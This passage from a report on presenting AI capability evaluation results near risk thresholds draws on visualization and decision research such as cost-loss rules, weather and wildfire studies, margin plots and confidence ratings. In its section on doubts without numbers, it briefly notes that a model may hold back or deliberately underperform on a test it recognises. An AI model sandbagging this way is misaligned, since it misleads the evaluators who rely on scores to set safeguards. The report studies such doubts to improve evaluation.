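| Display | Average error in estimates, no average marked | Decisions, no average marked | Decisions, average marked |
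|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot, 20 dots | 8.6 points | Paid too readily | About right |
| Density curve | 12.4 points | About right | Slightly too reluctant |
| Animation, 20 outcomes | 14.0 points | Too reluctant | More reluctant |
| 95% interval | 14.8 points | Too reluctant | More reluctant |

Dotplots gave the best estimates by a clear margin, but people made less biased decisions with plain density curves. When the spread was large, people paid too readily with every display, typically once the chance of winning reached about 72% instead of 82%. Density curves and intervals without a marked average led to the least bias in that case. Kale and colleagues conclude that density curves without averages supported the best decisions overall. This ranking is less certain than the ranking for estimates because it changed with the spread. In the last column, only the change for dotplots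 was statistically reliable.

Participants' descriptions of their strategies help explain this. Of the 442 people who gave a usable description, 62% relied only on how far apart the two distributions were, and 8% mentioned comparing that distance with the spread. On a fixed axis, distance is a poor guide. A player who improved the score 95% of the time moved the distribution by about 8 points when the spread was small, while a player who improved it only 72% of the time moved it by about 9 points when the spread was large. Someone judging by distance alone would rate the second player slightly higher.

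Marking the average with a line encourages people to rely on it. The line had little effect on their estimates, but in most cases it made their decisions slightly worse. Of the 67 people who started with marked averages and relied on them, 44 kept trying to locate the average by eye after the lines disappeared.

None of this fully explains why the best format differed between the two tasks. Kale and colleagues suggest that people may read the same chart differently for different purposes, or may give a probability more or less weight in a decision than their own estimate justifies. The study also paid bonuses only for the decisions, so people may have taken less care over the estimates. Two errors may also have cancelled out. People using density curves underestimated how much the player helped, which would offset any general eagerness to pay, while people using dotplots underestimated it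 less and so paid too readily. If so, the density curve's advantage could disappear in decisions where people lean towards caution.

The animation's poor results also suggest that displaying outcomes one at a time is not enough. Animation users could have made a good estimate by watching how often the two teams' scores changed places, but only 19 of the 121 who described their approach did this. Even among dotplot users, only 37% mentioned counting dots.

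The decision about a capability threshold is simpler than the one in this game because it involves one distribution and a fixed line. The right approach is to judge how much of the distribution is past the line. Kale's charts had such a line, marking the points needed to win. About 42% of dotplot users and 41% of animation users described judging the share beyond it, compared with about 30% of people using intervals or density curves. Counting displays may therefore lead more people to judge that share, even if many still go by distance.

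Judging an evaluation result by the distance between the score and the threshold would be a serious mistake. A score of 54% is six points below a 60% threshold whether the model attempted 100 tasks or 400, but the chance that the model has reached the threshold is about 11% with 100 tasks and 1% with 400. A 20-dot plot would show two dots past the threshold for 100 tasks and none for 400. Putting the 54% in the caption instead of marking it on the plot would give readers one less reason to judge by distance.

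## Results near a threshold

A decision maker who knows there is an 11% chance that a model has reached the threshold still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. People who salt roads or protect crops have the same problem when a weather forecast is uncertain, and meteorologists have studied it since the 1920s. Their usual answer, the cost-loss rule, depends on the cost of a precaution and the size of the loss it would prevent, neither of which is shown in a chart of the result.

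### When an 11% chance is high enough

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not a danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. If the probability of danger is p, going without the precaution costs pL on average. The precaution is cheaper when pL is greater than C, so the action threshold is p = C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule this way for people who use weather forecasts.

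Suppose stronger safeguards would cost a developer $1 million, and a model past the 60% threshold would do $20 million of harm without them. C/L is then 5%. If there is an 11% chance that the model is past the threshold, the developer should add the safeguards, because going without would cost $2.2 million on average. If the harm were only $5 million, C/L would be 20%, and going without would cost $550,000 on average, which is less than the safeguards. But if the tasks came in 20 families, the chance would be about 21% and the average cost would be $1.05 million, so the developer should add the safeguards, and an analyst who overlooked the families would get the decision wrong.

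Action thresholds in other fields are often low. Richardson lists estimates of 12.5% for gritting winter roads, 3% for drying raisins, and 1% to 12% for deciding how much fuel to load on an aircraft. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, count human suffering as a loss, but point out that the rule works only if someone can quantify it. Quantifying the harm from dangerous AI abilities is very hard, but a rough number may be enough. If the chance is 11%, a committee only has to agree on whether the harm would be more than about nine times the cost of the safeguards.

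The rule also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If safeguards prevented only 40% of the harm, the action threshold in the first case would rise from 5% to 12.5%, and an 11% chance would no longer justify them. The rule further assumes that the decision maker cares only about the average cost over many decisions. A regulator who makes a few decisions a year, any of which could end in a catastrophe, has reason to act at a lower probability. Finally, the rule treats the harm as jumping from zero to L at exactly 60%, although a model with a true rate of 61% is hardly more dangerous than one at 59%.

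### Acting when the bar reaches the line

Many readers just check whether the uncertainty on the chart reaches the threshold line. In *Decisions in the Balance*, Matzen and colleagues studied this with a task based on the power cuts some electricity companies make before high winds to stop damaged power lines from starting wildfires. Participants saw uncertain forecasts of wind speed and decided whether to shut down a circuit. The researchers varied the probability that the wind would cross a critical speed.

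The first of their four experiments compared 15 kinds of chart and five kinds of text. In the second, participants could choose which charts to see, and in the third they could combine several. The fourth tested professional grid operators who had dealt with real power cuts of this kind.

The same forecasts led to very different decisions depending on how the researchers displayed them. Participants went mainly by how wide the uncertainty looked and whether any of it crossed the critical line, even when they could choose or combine charts. The professionals were more cautious overall, but the same visual cues influenced them. The result is more relevant to AI than most because grid operators, like safety officials, use uncertain measurements and a fixed limit to make costly decisions about rare dangers.

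The width of an interval alone is a poor guide to the chance of exceeding a limit. A model that solves 228 of 400 tasks, or 57%, has a 95% interval of 52% to 62%. A model that solves 54 of 100 has an interval twice as wide, but the chance that the true rate is at least 60% is about 11% for both. A reader who took width as a sign of danger would wrongly judge the second model more likely to exceed the limit.

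Whether the bar crosses the line is more informative, but it depends on which interval the analyst draws. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports that in earlier versions of the wind task, people shut off the power more readily when the chart showed a 95% interval rather than a 50% interval. The forecast winds were equally dangerous in both cases, but the wider interval reached the line sooner.

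### Matching the interval to the action threshold

If readers act whenever an interval reaches the capability threshold, an analyst can use this habit to help them make the right decision. A central interval that covers a share c of the distribution leaves a probability of (1 − c)/2 beyond each end. When its upper end touches the threshold, the probability of exceeding the threshold is (1 − c)/2, so these readers act at that probability or higher.

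To make the habit match an action threshold of t, the analyst sets (1 − c)/2 equal to t, so c = 1 − 2t. A 5% action threshold requires a 90% interval, and a 25% threshold requires a 50% interval. The table applies this to the running example, first with independent tasks and then with the tasks grouped into 20 families.

| Interval | Matching action threshold | 54 of 100, independent tasks | 54 of 100, tasks in 20 families |
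|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 44% to 64%, reaches 60% | 40% to 68%, reaches 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 46% to 62%, reaches 60% | 42% to 66%, reaches 60% |
| 80% | 10% | 48% to 60.4%, reaches 60% | 45% to 63%, reaches 60% |
| 68% (one standard error) | 16% | 49% to 59%, falls short | 47% to 61%, reaches 60% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% to 58%, falls short | 48% to 60.2%, reaches 60% |
| 50% | 25% | 51% to 57%, falls short | 49% to 59%, falls short |

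Readers who take a precaution whenever a 95% interval reaches the threshold act as if the possible loss were 40 times as bad as the precaution. If they apply the same rule to the one-standard-error bars that AI developers usually draw, they act as if it were about six times as bad. An analyst who chooses the interval, even by accepting a software default, therefore largely decides for these readers when to act.

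The match is exact only for an interval taken from the same distribution as the exceedance probability, such as the Beta curve. In the running example, a confidence interval comes close only with a flat prior. The formula stops working for action thresholds above 50%, where the estimate itself would have to be past the line. Each interval suits only one action threshold, so a chart for organisations with different action thresholds needs several intervals or a printed probability.

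The payoffs in the wind task show why a 50% interval worked well there. *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, by Matzen, Stites and colleagues, describes a version in which participants earned 5 cents for each correct decision. Shutting down the circuit cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind crossed the limit cost 10 cents. If the chance of crossing is p, shutting down earns 5p − 2 cents on average and leaving the circuit on earns 5(1 − p) − 10p cents. These averages are equal when p is 35%.

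A needless shutdown left participants 7 cents worse off than the correct choice would have, and a missed danger left them 13 cents worse off, so the action threshold is 7/(7 + 13), or 35%. Dividing the 2-cent cost by the 10-cent penalty would incorrectly give 20%, because it leaves out the reward for being right. A developer should count benefits in the same way, including the value of a useful model that safeguards would delay.

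The chances in the task included 25% and 50% but nothing in between, so participants did best by leaving the power on at 25% and shutting it off at 50%. Fygenson and colleagues, who used the same payoffs, point out that a 50% interval at most touches the line when the chance is 25%. Someone who shut off the power only when the interval extended above the line would therefore make the best choice every time. With a penalty of $1 instead of 10 cents, the action threshold would have been about 6%, and the same rule would have left the power on far too often.

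### Testing more before deciding

When a result is this close to the threshold, the developer can also run more tests. The cost-loss rule sets an upper limit on their value. With a perfect test, the developer would buy the $1 million safeguards only if the model had reached the threshold, which would cost $110,000 on average. If the possible harm is $20 million, the best choice without the test is to buy the safeguards for $1 million, so the test is worth up to $890,000. If the harm is $5 million, the best choice without the test is to forgo the safeguards, at an average cost of $550,000, so the test is worth up to $440,000. A real test with a few hundred more tasks would be worth less because it would leave some doubt.

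People may not pay for information even when it is cheap. In an experiment by Matzen and colleagues, 192 participants recruited online decided whether to leave the power on. They started each decision with one wind forecast and could add up to 19 more. When extra forecasts were free, they typically looked at five or six in total, and at more when the decision was close. When each extra forecast cost a cent, they looked at far fewer, and many guessed from the first one alone. If that was the lowest forecast, they left the power on too often.

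The researchers doubt that such a small cost would deter professionals. But an AI developer in a hurry to release a model might also stop after one run. The decision would then depend heavily on whether that run happened to score high or low.

### Salting roads when the forecast is near freezing

Printing a probability avoids having to choose an interval. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) studied how people use printed probabilities in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes in detail three experiments in which students ran a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) was one sixth, so the best policy was to salt whenever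 the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

In the first experiment, 304 participants saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of nights out of 100. Others received advice from a program that applied the 17% rule, and the rest saw only the temperature. LeClerc measured how much worse each group's decisions were, on average, than the best possible ones.

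| Information added to the temperature | Average shortfall per night | Failed to salt when the chance was 17% to 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of freezing as a percentage | $223 | 65% of nights |
| Chance of freezing as nights out of 100 | $205 | 54% |
| Advice to salt or not | $293 | 51% |
| Nothing | $330 | 51% |

People who saw a probability made better decisions overall. They salted on 77% of the nights when they should have and 16% of the nights when they shouldn't, compared with 70% and 26% for the other two groups. But when the chance was only just high enough to justify salting, those who saw a percentage salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. This is worrying for AI safety, because an official whose threshold for acting is 5% might see "11%" and think it too small to matter.

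LeClerc's participants seem to have set their action thresholds by intuition. Among those who saw a percentage and reported using a cut-off, the average was 31%, nearly double the correct figure. Of the 155 people who saw a probability in either form, only two said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty. People who saw only the temperature added their own safety margin. The most common cut-off, reported by them and others, was 34°F, two degrees above freezing.

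The figures for salting decisions come only from participants who started with the more accurate forecasts. Among those who started with the less accurate forecasts, showing the probability had no clear benefit, and trust in the forecasts stayed low even after their accuracy improved.

LeClerc found that advice alone did not help overall. A second experiment, with 169 participants, tested whether people ignored the advice because they didn't understand it. Some were shown the calculation behind the 17% rule, and others were told why following it would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation improved average results. The advice did reduce the share of wrong decisions near the action threshold, from 41% to about 35%.

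The third experiment, with 178 participants, combined advice with a probability. This reduced the expected cost per night from $1,121 to $1,034 with percentages and $1,054 with counts. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but no group in that experiment saw a probability without advice. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reported that adding advice did not improve on the probability alone. People who saw a percentage with advice still failed to salt on 60% of the nights just above the action threshold.

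None of the three experiments gave the same people both the chance of freezing and the 17% figure to compare it with. A memo about an AI result could easily give both numbers: "The chance that the model has reached the threshold is 11%. We agreed in advance to add safeguards at 5%." This wording is untested, but it supplies the comparison that almost none of LeClerc's participants made for themselves.

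### Drawn edges on hurricane maps

Readers can mistake the edge of an uncertainty display for the edge of the danger, as with hurricane maps. These maps usually show a cone around the storm's likely path. If the cone contains two thirds of the likely paths, there is a one-in-three chance that the storm will travel outside it. Boone and colleagues (2018) found that residents were more willing to evacuate if they lived inside the cone.

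Readers also misinterpret the cone's width. Ruginski, Boone and colleagues (2016) showed students forecast maps and asked them to rate the damage they expected from 1 to 7 (Padilla describes the design in seminar slides). Students expected more damage when the cone was wider, apparently because they mistook greater uncertainty for a stronger storm. Those who saw separate possible paths instead of a cone expected less damage.

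Hullman and Christiansen, in *How to Get Better at Embracing Unknowns*, explain that showing separate storm paths instead of a cone prevents people from mistaking the cone for the size of the storm, but many then think damage is more likely where a line crosses the coast than in the gaps between lines. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, also expected viewers to think the storm was weaker where the paths were further apart. The paths are only examples, and a place between two of them can be in as much danger as a place on one.

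A forecast of AI abilities over the coming year could cause similar errors. If a widening band reaches the capability threshold in June, an executive might think the danger is impossible before June. The executive might also think the band widens because the models will become more dangerous, rather than because the forecast becomes less certain. Drawing 20 possible curves instead would avoid the band's sharp edge, but readers might give too much weight to the particular dates when those curves cross the threshold.

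### Four ways to mark the limit

An analyst can mark a capability threshold in several ways, which leave different parts of the decision to the reader.

| Method | What the reader sees for 54 of 100 | What the reader still has to decide or find out |
|---|---|---|
| Line on an interval plot | A 90% interval from 46% to 62%, crossing a line at 60% | Whether crossing matters for this interval |
| Stated exceedance probability | "11%" | Whether 11% is high enough to act on |
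| Coloured category | Amber | What chance amber stands for, and what to do about it |
| Margin plot | An interval that extends past the largest acceptable value | Whether the standard of proof is too strict or too lenient |

An interval plot with a line at the limit shows both the score and its distance from the limit. The line can also mark the boundary between actions. *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts* (Odbert and Shapland, 2022), a set of slides from the UK's Met Office, shows a forecast road temperature of +1.5°C beside a line at 0°C, with "Take action" on one side and "No action" on the other. The single best forecast is on the no-action side, but the road could still freeze. Labels like these are useful only if the interval matches the probability threshold for action. Otherwise they encourage people to act, or not to act, at a probability that nobody chose.

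A stated probability answers the decision maker's question most directly and lets people with different stakes use the same figure, but it hides how the analyst arrived at it. An 11% chance could come from a score of 54% on 100 tasks or 57% on 400, and only the first would be likely to change much with more testing. Printing the score and the number of tasks beside the probability solves this. The probability also leaves out any expert doubts that the analyst could not put into numbers.

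Colours are quick to read but can change how serious a risk seems. In *Transparent Risks* (2024), people were less likely to evacuate from a wildfire when the map used transparency to show risk, and drawing borders around the zones partly reversed this. The follow-up, *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025), reports evidence that people take darker colours to mean more risk. A developer who showed uncertain results in a paler shade could therefore make a poorly measured danger look small.

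Categories are also coarse. Suppose green means a chance below 5%, amber 5% to 20%, and red above 20%. Chances of 6% and 19% would both be amber, but the running example would change from amber to red if the tasks came in families. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested coloured grids that classify risks by likelihood and impact. Their two online experiments, with 2,699 participants, found that the grids were not always easier to understand than text.

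Medical researchers use a margin plot to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. They then plot an interval for the difference between the drugs, with one line at zero and another at the margin. If the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin, the new drug passes, even though it may be slightly worse. If the interval crosses the margin, the researchers have not shown that the drug is good enough, even if the estimate itself is on the acceptable side.

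A developer could use the same plot to show that a new model is not much more capable than a predecessor with adequate safeguards. Suppose the predecessor solved 50 of 100 tasks, the new model solved 54 of the same 100, and the margin is 10 percentage points. If the models' results across tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to 14 points. The interval extends above the margin, so the new model doesn't pass. With the same success rates on 400 tasks, the interval would run from −1 to 9 points and the model would pass.

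The 4-point difference is not statistically significant with either number of tasks. A reader reassured by "no significant difference" would accept the small test as readily as the large one, so a developer could pass by testing too little. With a margin plot, an imprecise test counts against the developer, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

When each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, standards can fall a little with every approval. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. The same can happen with AI models, which succeed each other quickly. Five releases that each added 8 points might all pass against their predecessors, even though the total increase would be 40 points. Comparing every model with the same fixed reference, or with the capability threshold itself, prevents this.

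The conclusion from a margin plot still depends on the interval's confidence level. Drug trials commonly use 95%, which corresponds to an action threshold of 2.5%. A developer with an action threshold of 5% would use 90%. This logic is well established in medicine, but it is uncertain whether officials would read the plot correctly for an AI result. The plot has reference lines at zero and at the margin, and someone used to ordinary charts might check whether the interval crosses zero instead of the margin.

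### What a pass/fail label discards

A pass/fail label reduces all of this to one word, whose meaning depends on who has the burden of proof. One rule might pass any model that scores below 60%. A stricter rule might require the upper end of the model's 95% interval to be below 60%, which on 100 tasks means a score of 50% or less. The running example passes only under the first rule.

| Rule, on a test of 100 tasks | Chance of passing a model with a true rate of 60% | Chance of failing a model with a true rate of 50% |
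|---|---|---|
| Pass if the score is below 60% | 46% | 3% |
| Pass if the 95% interval is below 60% | 3% | 46% |

The first rule lets through almost half of the models that are exactly at the threshold. The second rule stops nearly all of them, but it also stops almost half of the models that are 10 points below. Only adding more tasks can reduce both kinds of error. With 400 tasks, a model could pass the second rule with a score of up to 55%.

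Someone who sees only the label cannot apply a different action threshold. Richardson shows that yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead gave users with a C/L of about 30% up to two fifths of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but were worthless to users with a C/L below 20% or above 60%. Forecasts that gave a probability were more valuable to every user. An AI developer, a regulator and a hospital that wants to use the model also differ in C/L, so a label that suits one may be useless to the others.

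Labels are also hard to combine. Suppose a model has an 11% chance of having reached the threshold for cyberattacks and, independently, an 11% chance of having reached the one for biological weapons. The chance that it has reached at least one is 1 − 0.89², or about 21%. If either would cause the same loss and one set of safeguards would prevent both, a regulator with an action threshold of 20% should require those safeguards, but could not tell this from two "pass" labels.

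When the action threshold is low, most warnings will turn out to be unnecessary, even if whoever issues them makes no mistakes. LeClerc prepared a version of the salting game with a $5,000 penalty, which made the correct action threshold 20%, and varied the chance of freezing at which the advice recommended salting. The last column below shows the cost of salting on every recommended night plus the penalties for missed freezes.

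| Chance at which the program advised salting | Warnings in 60 nights | False alarms | Freezes missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The 20% rule costs the least, although 64% of its warnings are false alarms. A 40% rule reduces that share only to 53% and misses 11 of the 18 freezes. False alarms can also make people stop trusting a warning system. In the original game, where nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, participants followed the advice for an average of only three nights before giving up on it. A regulator who flags models at a low chance of danger should expect most flagged models to be below the threshold, and should explain this before issuing the first warning.

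Institutions may still have good reasons to want a label. Officials often ask for less detail. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told meteorologists in 2013 that "we need less data and more decision-level information". Someone has to decide whether to release the model. A rule set in advance makes it harder for a company to conclude, once a valuable model is finished, that an 11% chance is acceptable after all. A fixed rule also lets a regulator treat competing developers alike and lets outsiders check whether a developer kept its word. It avoids relying on each reader's sense of what counts as a high probability, which was badly off in the salting game.

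An institution that fixes the rule in advance can get most of these benefits and still publish the probability. A result might read "Fail: 11% chance of having reached the threshold, limit 5%", with the score and number of tasks below. A label can also start a review instead of ending one, as a score at one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds does. A low limit makes sense for this purpose, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review.

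## Showing doubts that have no number

In a result such as "Fail: 11% chance of having reached the threshold, limit 5%", the 11% includes only the doubts that an analyst could quantify, even though the result looks complete. The figure depends on the assumptions that the developer gave the model good prompts and tools, that the model had not seen the answers, that it did its best, and that the tasks resemble the real danger.

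When experts can't put a number on their doubts, they can still use words or symbols to rate how much to trust a result. Researchers call this rating qualitative confidence. The few experiments on it suggest that people use these ratings, though not always as the experts intended.

### Doubts that point in one direction

| Doubt | Likely effect on the score | What a chart could show |
|---|---|---|
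| Weak prompts or tools | Too low | An arrow towards higher values |
| A model that holds back | Too low | An arrow towards higher values |
| Leaked test answers | Too high | A second score without the leaked tasks |
| Tasks unlike the real danger | Could be either | A rating in words, with the reason |

A score is a lower bound on ability if the prompts or tools are weak, or if the model holds back. The model might refuse steps that look harmful, or deliberately do badly on a test it recognises. Unrealistic tasks can make the score overstate or understate real-world ability, since real targets may be better defended than those in the test or much less well defended.

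Small errors of this kind matter near a threshold. If better tools would add three points to the true rate in the running example, the chance that the model reaches 60% rises from 11% to about 27%. Six points would raise it to about 50%. If instead ten of the 100 tasks had leaked and the model solved all ten, its score on the rest is 44 of 90, and the chance falls to about 2%. A developer who knows which tasks leaked can put a number on the doubt, as METR did when it recalculated a time horizon without its public tasks, but evaluators often know only the direction of the error.

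A one-sided mark could show that direction. The analyst could draw the usual interval from 44% to 64% and add a thin open arrow from its upper end, with the caption "Better tools could raise this result. The arrow's length has no meaning." Alternatively, the analyst could replace the interval with a tick at 46%, the one-sided 95% lower bound, and an arrow pointing up the scale from that tick. Starting the arrow at the score itself, 54%, would be a mistake, because luck in the choice of tasks may have put the score above the true rate.

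Nobody appears to have tested this kind of arrow on readers of AI results. One weakness is that it looks the same on a model that scored 10%, where better tools would have to add 50 points to matter. If earlier upgrades to the tools typically added three to six points, the caption should give that range.

### How a confidence rating changes decisions

Fygenson and colleagues used the power-cut task in three experiments on qualitative confidence with more than 900 members of the US public. Each chart showed the wind speed over the past hour and a 50% interval for the next hour. The danger began at 50 miles per hour, and the researchers varied the chance that the wind would cross that threshold.

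In the first experiment, 296 people each saw 36 charts. Some charts had a line of text below them that gave the forecasters' confidence in the prediction as low or high, and the rest had no rating. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier wind task, so shutting off the circuit was again the better choice only when the chance of crossing was above 35%.

The last column of the table shows how a low rating changed the odds of a shut-off (the number of shut-offs divided by the number of times people left the circuit on).

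| Chance of crossing | Better choice, and its average advantage | Change in the odds of a shut-off with low confidence, compared with no rating |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Leave on, by 2 cents | Up 84% |
| 50% | Shut off, by 3 cents | Down 26% |
| 75% | Shut off, by 8 cents | Down 42% |

An 84% rise in the odds is large enough to raise the share of participants who shut off the circuit from 50% to 65%. High confidence made little difference, except that it made people somewhat more likely to shut off the circuit when the chance of crossing was 95%.

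Low confidence moved people away from the better choice on both sides of 35%. At 25% the chart supported leaving the power on, and at 50% and 75% it supported shutting it off. People seem to have trusted the chart less and so become less willing to do whatever it supported. If low confidence had only made them more cautious, they would have shut off the circuit more often at every level of risk. Fygenson and colleagues similarly conclude that low confidence made people less sure which action the forecast supported.

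The outcomes that decided the bonuses followed the charted chances, so this change cost participants money on average. Outside a game, it can be sensible to discount a weak forecast. A reader who would have guessed 50% without a forecast, and who gives a weak forecast half the weight, would treat 25% as about 38% and shut off the power. The same reader would treat 75% as about 63% and still shut it off. With the same weighting, a reader whose own guess was 10% would treat a 50% forecast as 30% and leave the power on, as they would at 25%. A consistent reader could therefore have reason to change their decision on one side of the break-even point, but not on both. The group may have included both kinds of reader, and the researchers leave open how much a low rating should change a decision.

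For AI results, a low-confidence rating is worrying when the estimated chance is just above the action threshold. An official who has agreed to act at 5% could see "11%, low confidence" and decide that the evidence is too weak to justify expensive safeguards. But the experts may have given the low rating because the tools were poor, which would mean the real chance is probably higher. "Low confidence: the test probably understates the model's ability" would show the official which way the estimate is probably wrong, though this wording is untested too.

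### An earlier study that found more caution

Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, found that low confidence made people more careful. They adapted the road-salting game and kept its costs, so the 17% rule still applied. Participants managed an imaginary aid budget and used forecasts shown as quantile dotplots to decide each night whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru.

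In the first experiment, 90 people judged 12 forecasts with no confidence rating, then 36 with the forecasters' confidence given as high, medium or low. On average, they took too much risk without a rating, became more cautious as the stated confidence fell, and were more cautious than the best policy when it was low. But about half of the participants hardly changed the temperature at which they stopped sending blankets, while 17 moved it by more than 2°F.

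A second experiment, with another 90 people, also varied the spread of the forecasts. The rating had a smaller effect than in the first experiment, and people responded more to the spread, which they could see in the dots. Depending on the spread, 32% to 41% of participants took more risk when a forecast was rated low confidence than when it had no rating. People's trust in a forecast, however, followed the stated confidence and barely changed with the spread.

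Participants always saw the forecasts without a confidence rating first, so practice could explain part of the difference between forecasts with and without a rating. They saw the high and low ratings in random order, so practice cannot explain the difference between those.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. If low confidence leads people to treat a stated chance as closer to a middle value, the effect depends on which chances they see. In the first alpaca experiment, nine of the 12 forecasts put the chance of freezing at 31% or less, so moving towards the middle would usually mean sending more blankets. The wind charts covered chances on both sides of the middle more evenly. Padilla and colleagues also summarised choices mainly by the temperature at which people switched, which can miss opposite changes above and below that temperature. They did notice that choices became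 more erratic when confidence was low.

### Icons, blur and colour

In their other two experiments, Fygenson and colleagues compared ways of drawing the rating, which could now be low, medium or high. They added a small icon below the chart in one experiment and changed the look of the interval in the other. Lower confidence meant more blur, more transparency, or a change of colour from green through yellow to red. About 78 people used each design, and another group saw only text.

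A blurred interval looks wider, so blurring it would have changed the forecast as well as the confidence rating. The researchers instead drew a grey fog around the interval and made it darker for lower confidence.

Most designs, including blurred icons, coloured icons, coloured intervals and transparent intervals, worked about as well as text. The exceptions were transparent icons and the dark fog, for which the gap between low and high confidence was larger when the chance of crossing was 5% or 25% and smaller when it was 50% or 75%. These differences are tentative because they came from exploratory comparisons. The effect of medium confidence did not differ consistently from that of high confidence, so a chart may lose little by leaving out the medium level.

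Participants also rated separately how naturally each design suggested uncertainty and danger. The red-yellow-green scale suggested danger far more than the other icons did. The fog also suggested danger more than the blurred icons did, possibly because its dark edge looked solid. Patients in focus groups for *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention* reacted to red in a similar way. Most assumed that a 16% risk of heart disease was safe because it was far below 75%, but the red in a picture of a thermometer suggested a "danger zone".

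Colour could therefore reverse the message of an AI chart, because a dangerous model that evaluators had tested thoroughly would appear in green and a weak one that they had tested badly would appear in red. It would be safer to keep red for danger and state confidence in words, which are easy to add and did as well as most of the pictures.

### Evidence ratings in medicine and climate science

Medical reviewers express such doubts on a standard scale, GRADE, by rating the evidence for a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low quality. They may lower a rating because the evidence is indirect, for example when it comes from patients unlike those who will receive the treatment. AI evaluators face a closely similar problem when their test tasks differ from the real danger.

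*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials of GRADE-style labels with 2,140 US adults. Participants saw a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. In the second trial, some were told the evidence was high quality, some were told it was low quality, and some were told nothing about its quality. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

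| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness of eye protection |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |

People who saw no label responded much like those who saw "high". Leaving out the doubts may therefore lead officials who see only "11%" to assume that it rests on good evidence. The effects were small, however. In the first trial, the labels clearly changed how likely people said they were to wear eye protection, but in the second there was no clear change.

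The low rating also made the protection seem less effective, although the figures were the same. Weak evidence is a reason to be less sure of an effect, but not necessarily to think it is smaller. If officials react to AI results in the same way, a "low quality" label on evidence of danger will make the danger seem smaller.

In the first trial, more numerate participants responded more strongly to the labels. Schneider and colleagues also cite research in which expert panels that write medical guidelines made strong recommendations more often when the evidence was high quality. So technical readers may pay more attention to such ratings than the public does.

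The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. It rates confidence from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. It describes probabilities with seven defined phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Separate scales avoid a common ambiguity. For example, "We have low confidence that the model has reached the threshold" could mean that the chance is low or that nobody has tested the model properly.

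The likelihood phrases can also be too broad and overlap. "Unlikely" covers 0% to 33%, so it fits a chance of 2%, 11% or 30%, and it overlaps with "very unlikely", which covers 0% to 10%. Budescu (2016) recommended that the panel remove the overlaps and redefine its phrases to match how people naturally understand them.

Negative words such as "unlikely" can also suggest that the evidence rules something out. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports an experiment in which people looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount that was "unlikely". Most chose an amount outside the range of the climate models, but fewer did so when the phrase was "a small probability". An executive who reads that a model is "unlikely" to have reached a threshold might conclude that no result suggested it had. "There is a small probability, about 11%"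 is less open to this misreading and gives the number.

These experiments tested words for likelihood. There is much less research on how people understand the IPCC's confidence ratings, which are the closer model for AI evaluations.

### A four-part diagram for executives

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) introduces a display designed for people who decide whether to release an AI model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In the paper's example, the claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and the supporting argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

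The diagram rates the case on four factors: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and a numerical level of confidence. "Agreement" means that outside parties with different incentives, such as regulators, have thoroughly reviewed the case. A short text accompanies the diagram, and the evaluator can add a signed statement explaining which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove the claim wrong.

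In the example, numerical confidence is low even though the case does well on the other factors, because the method multiplies the probabilities of the parts. If a claim depends on seven independent parts that must all hold, and confidence in each is 90%, confidence in the claim is 0.9⁷, or 48%. To reach 95% overall, each part needs 0.95 to the power of 1/7, or 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that experts could justify such figures for judgements about future attacks, and a full safety case would have many more than seven parts.

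The low number is therefore weaker evidence about the model than an executive might think. It would rise if several independent lines of evidence supported the same claim, because the claim would still have support if one of them failed. Barrett and colleagues advise using these numbers to compare versions of an argument, not as reliable absolute values, so it is odd to show an executive the number beside three ratings meant to be taken at face value. The text should at least explain why the number is low.

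The separate ratings still help a decision maker choose what to ask for, which is more or better tests if the evidence is poor and outside review if agreement is lacking. A single "medium confidence" rating would not show which is needed.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest a density curve of possible losses, but their analysis could not produce the data needed to draw one. They did not test either picture on readers, though they recommend that developers do so before relying on one.

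### Belief and plausibility

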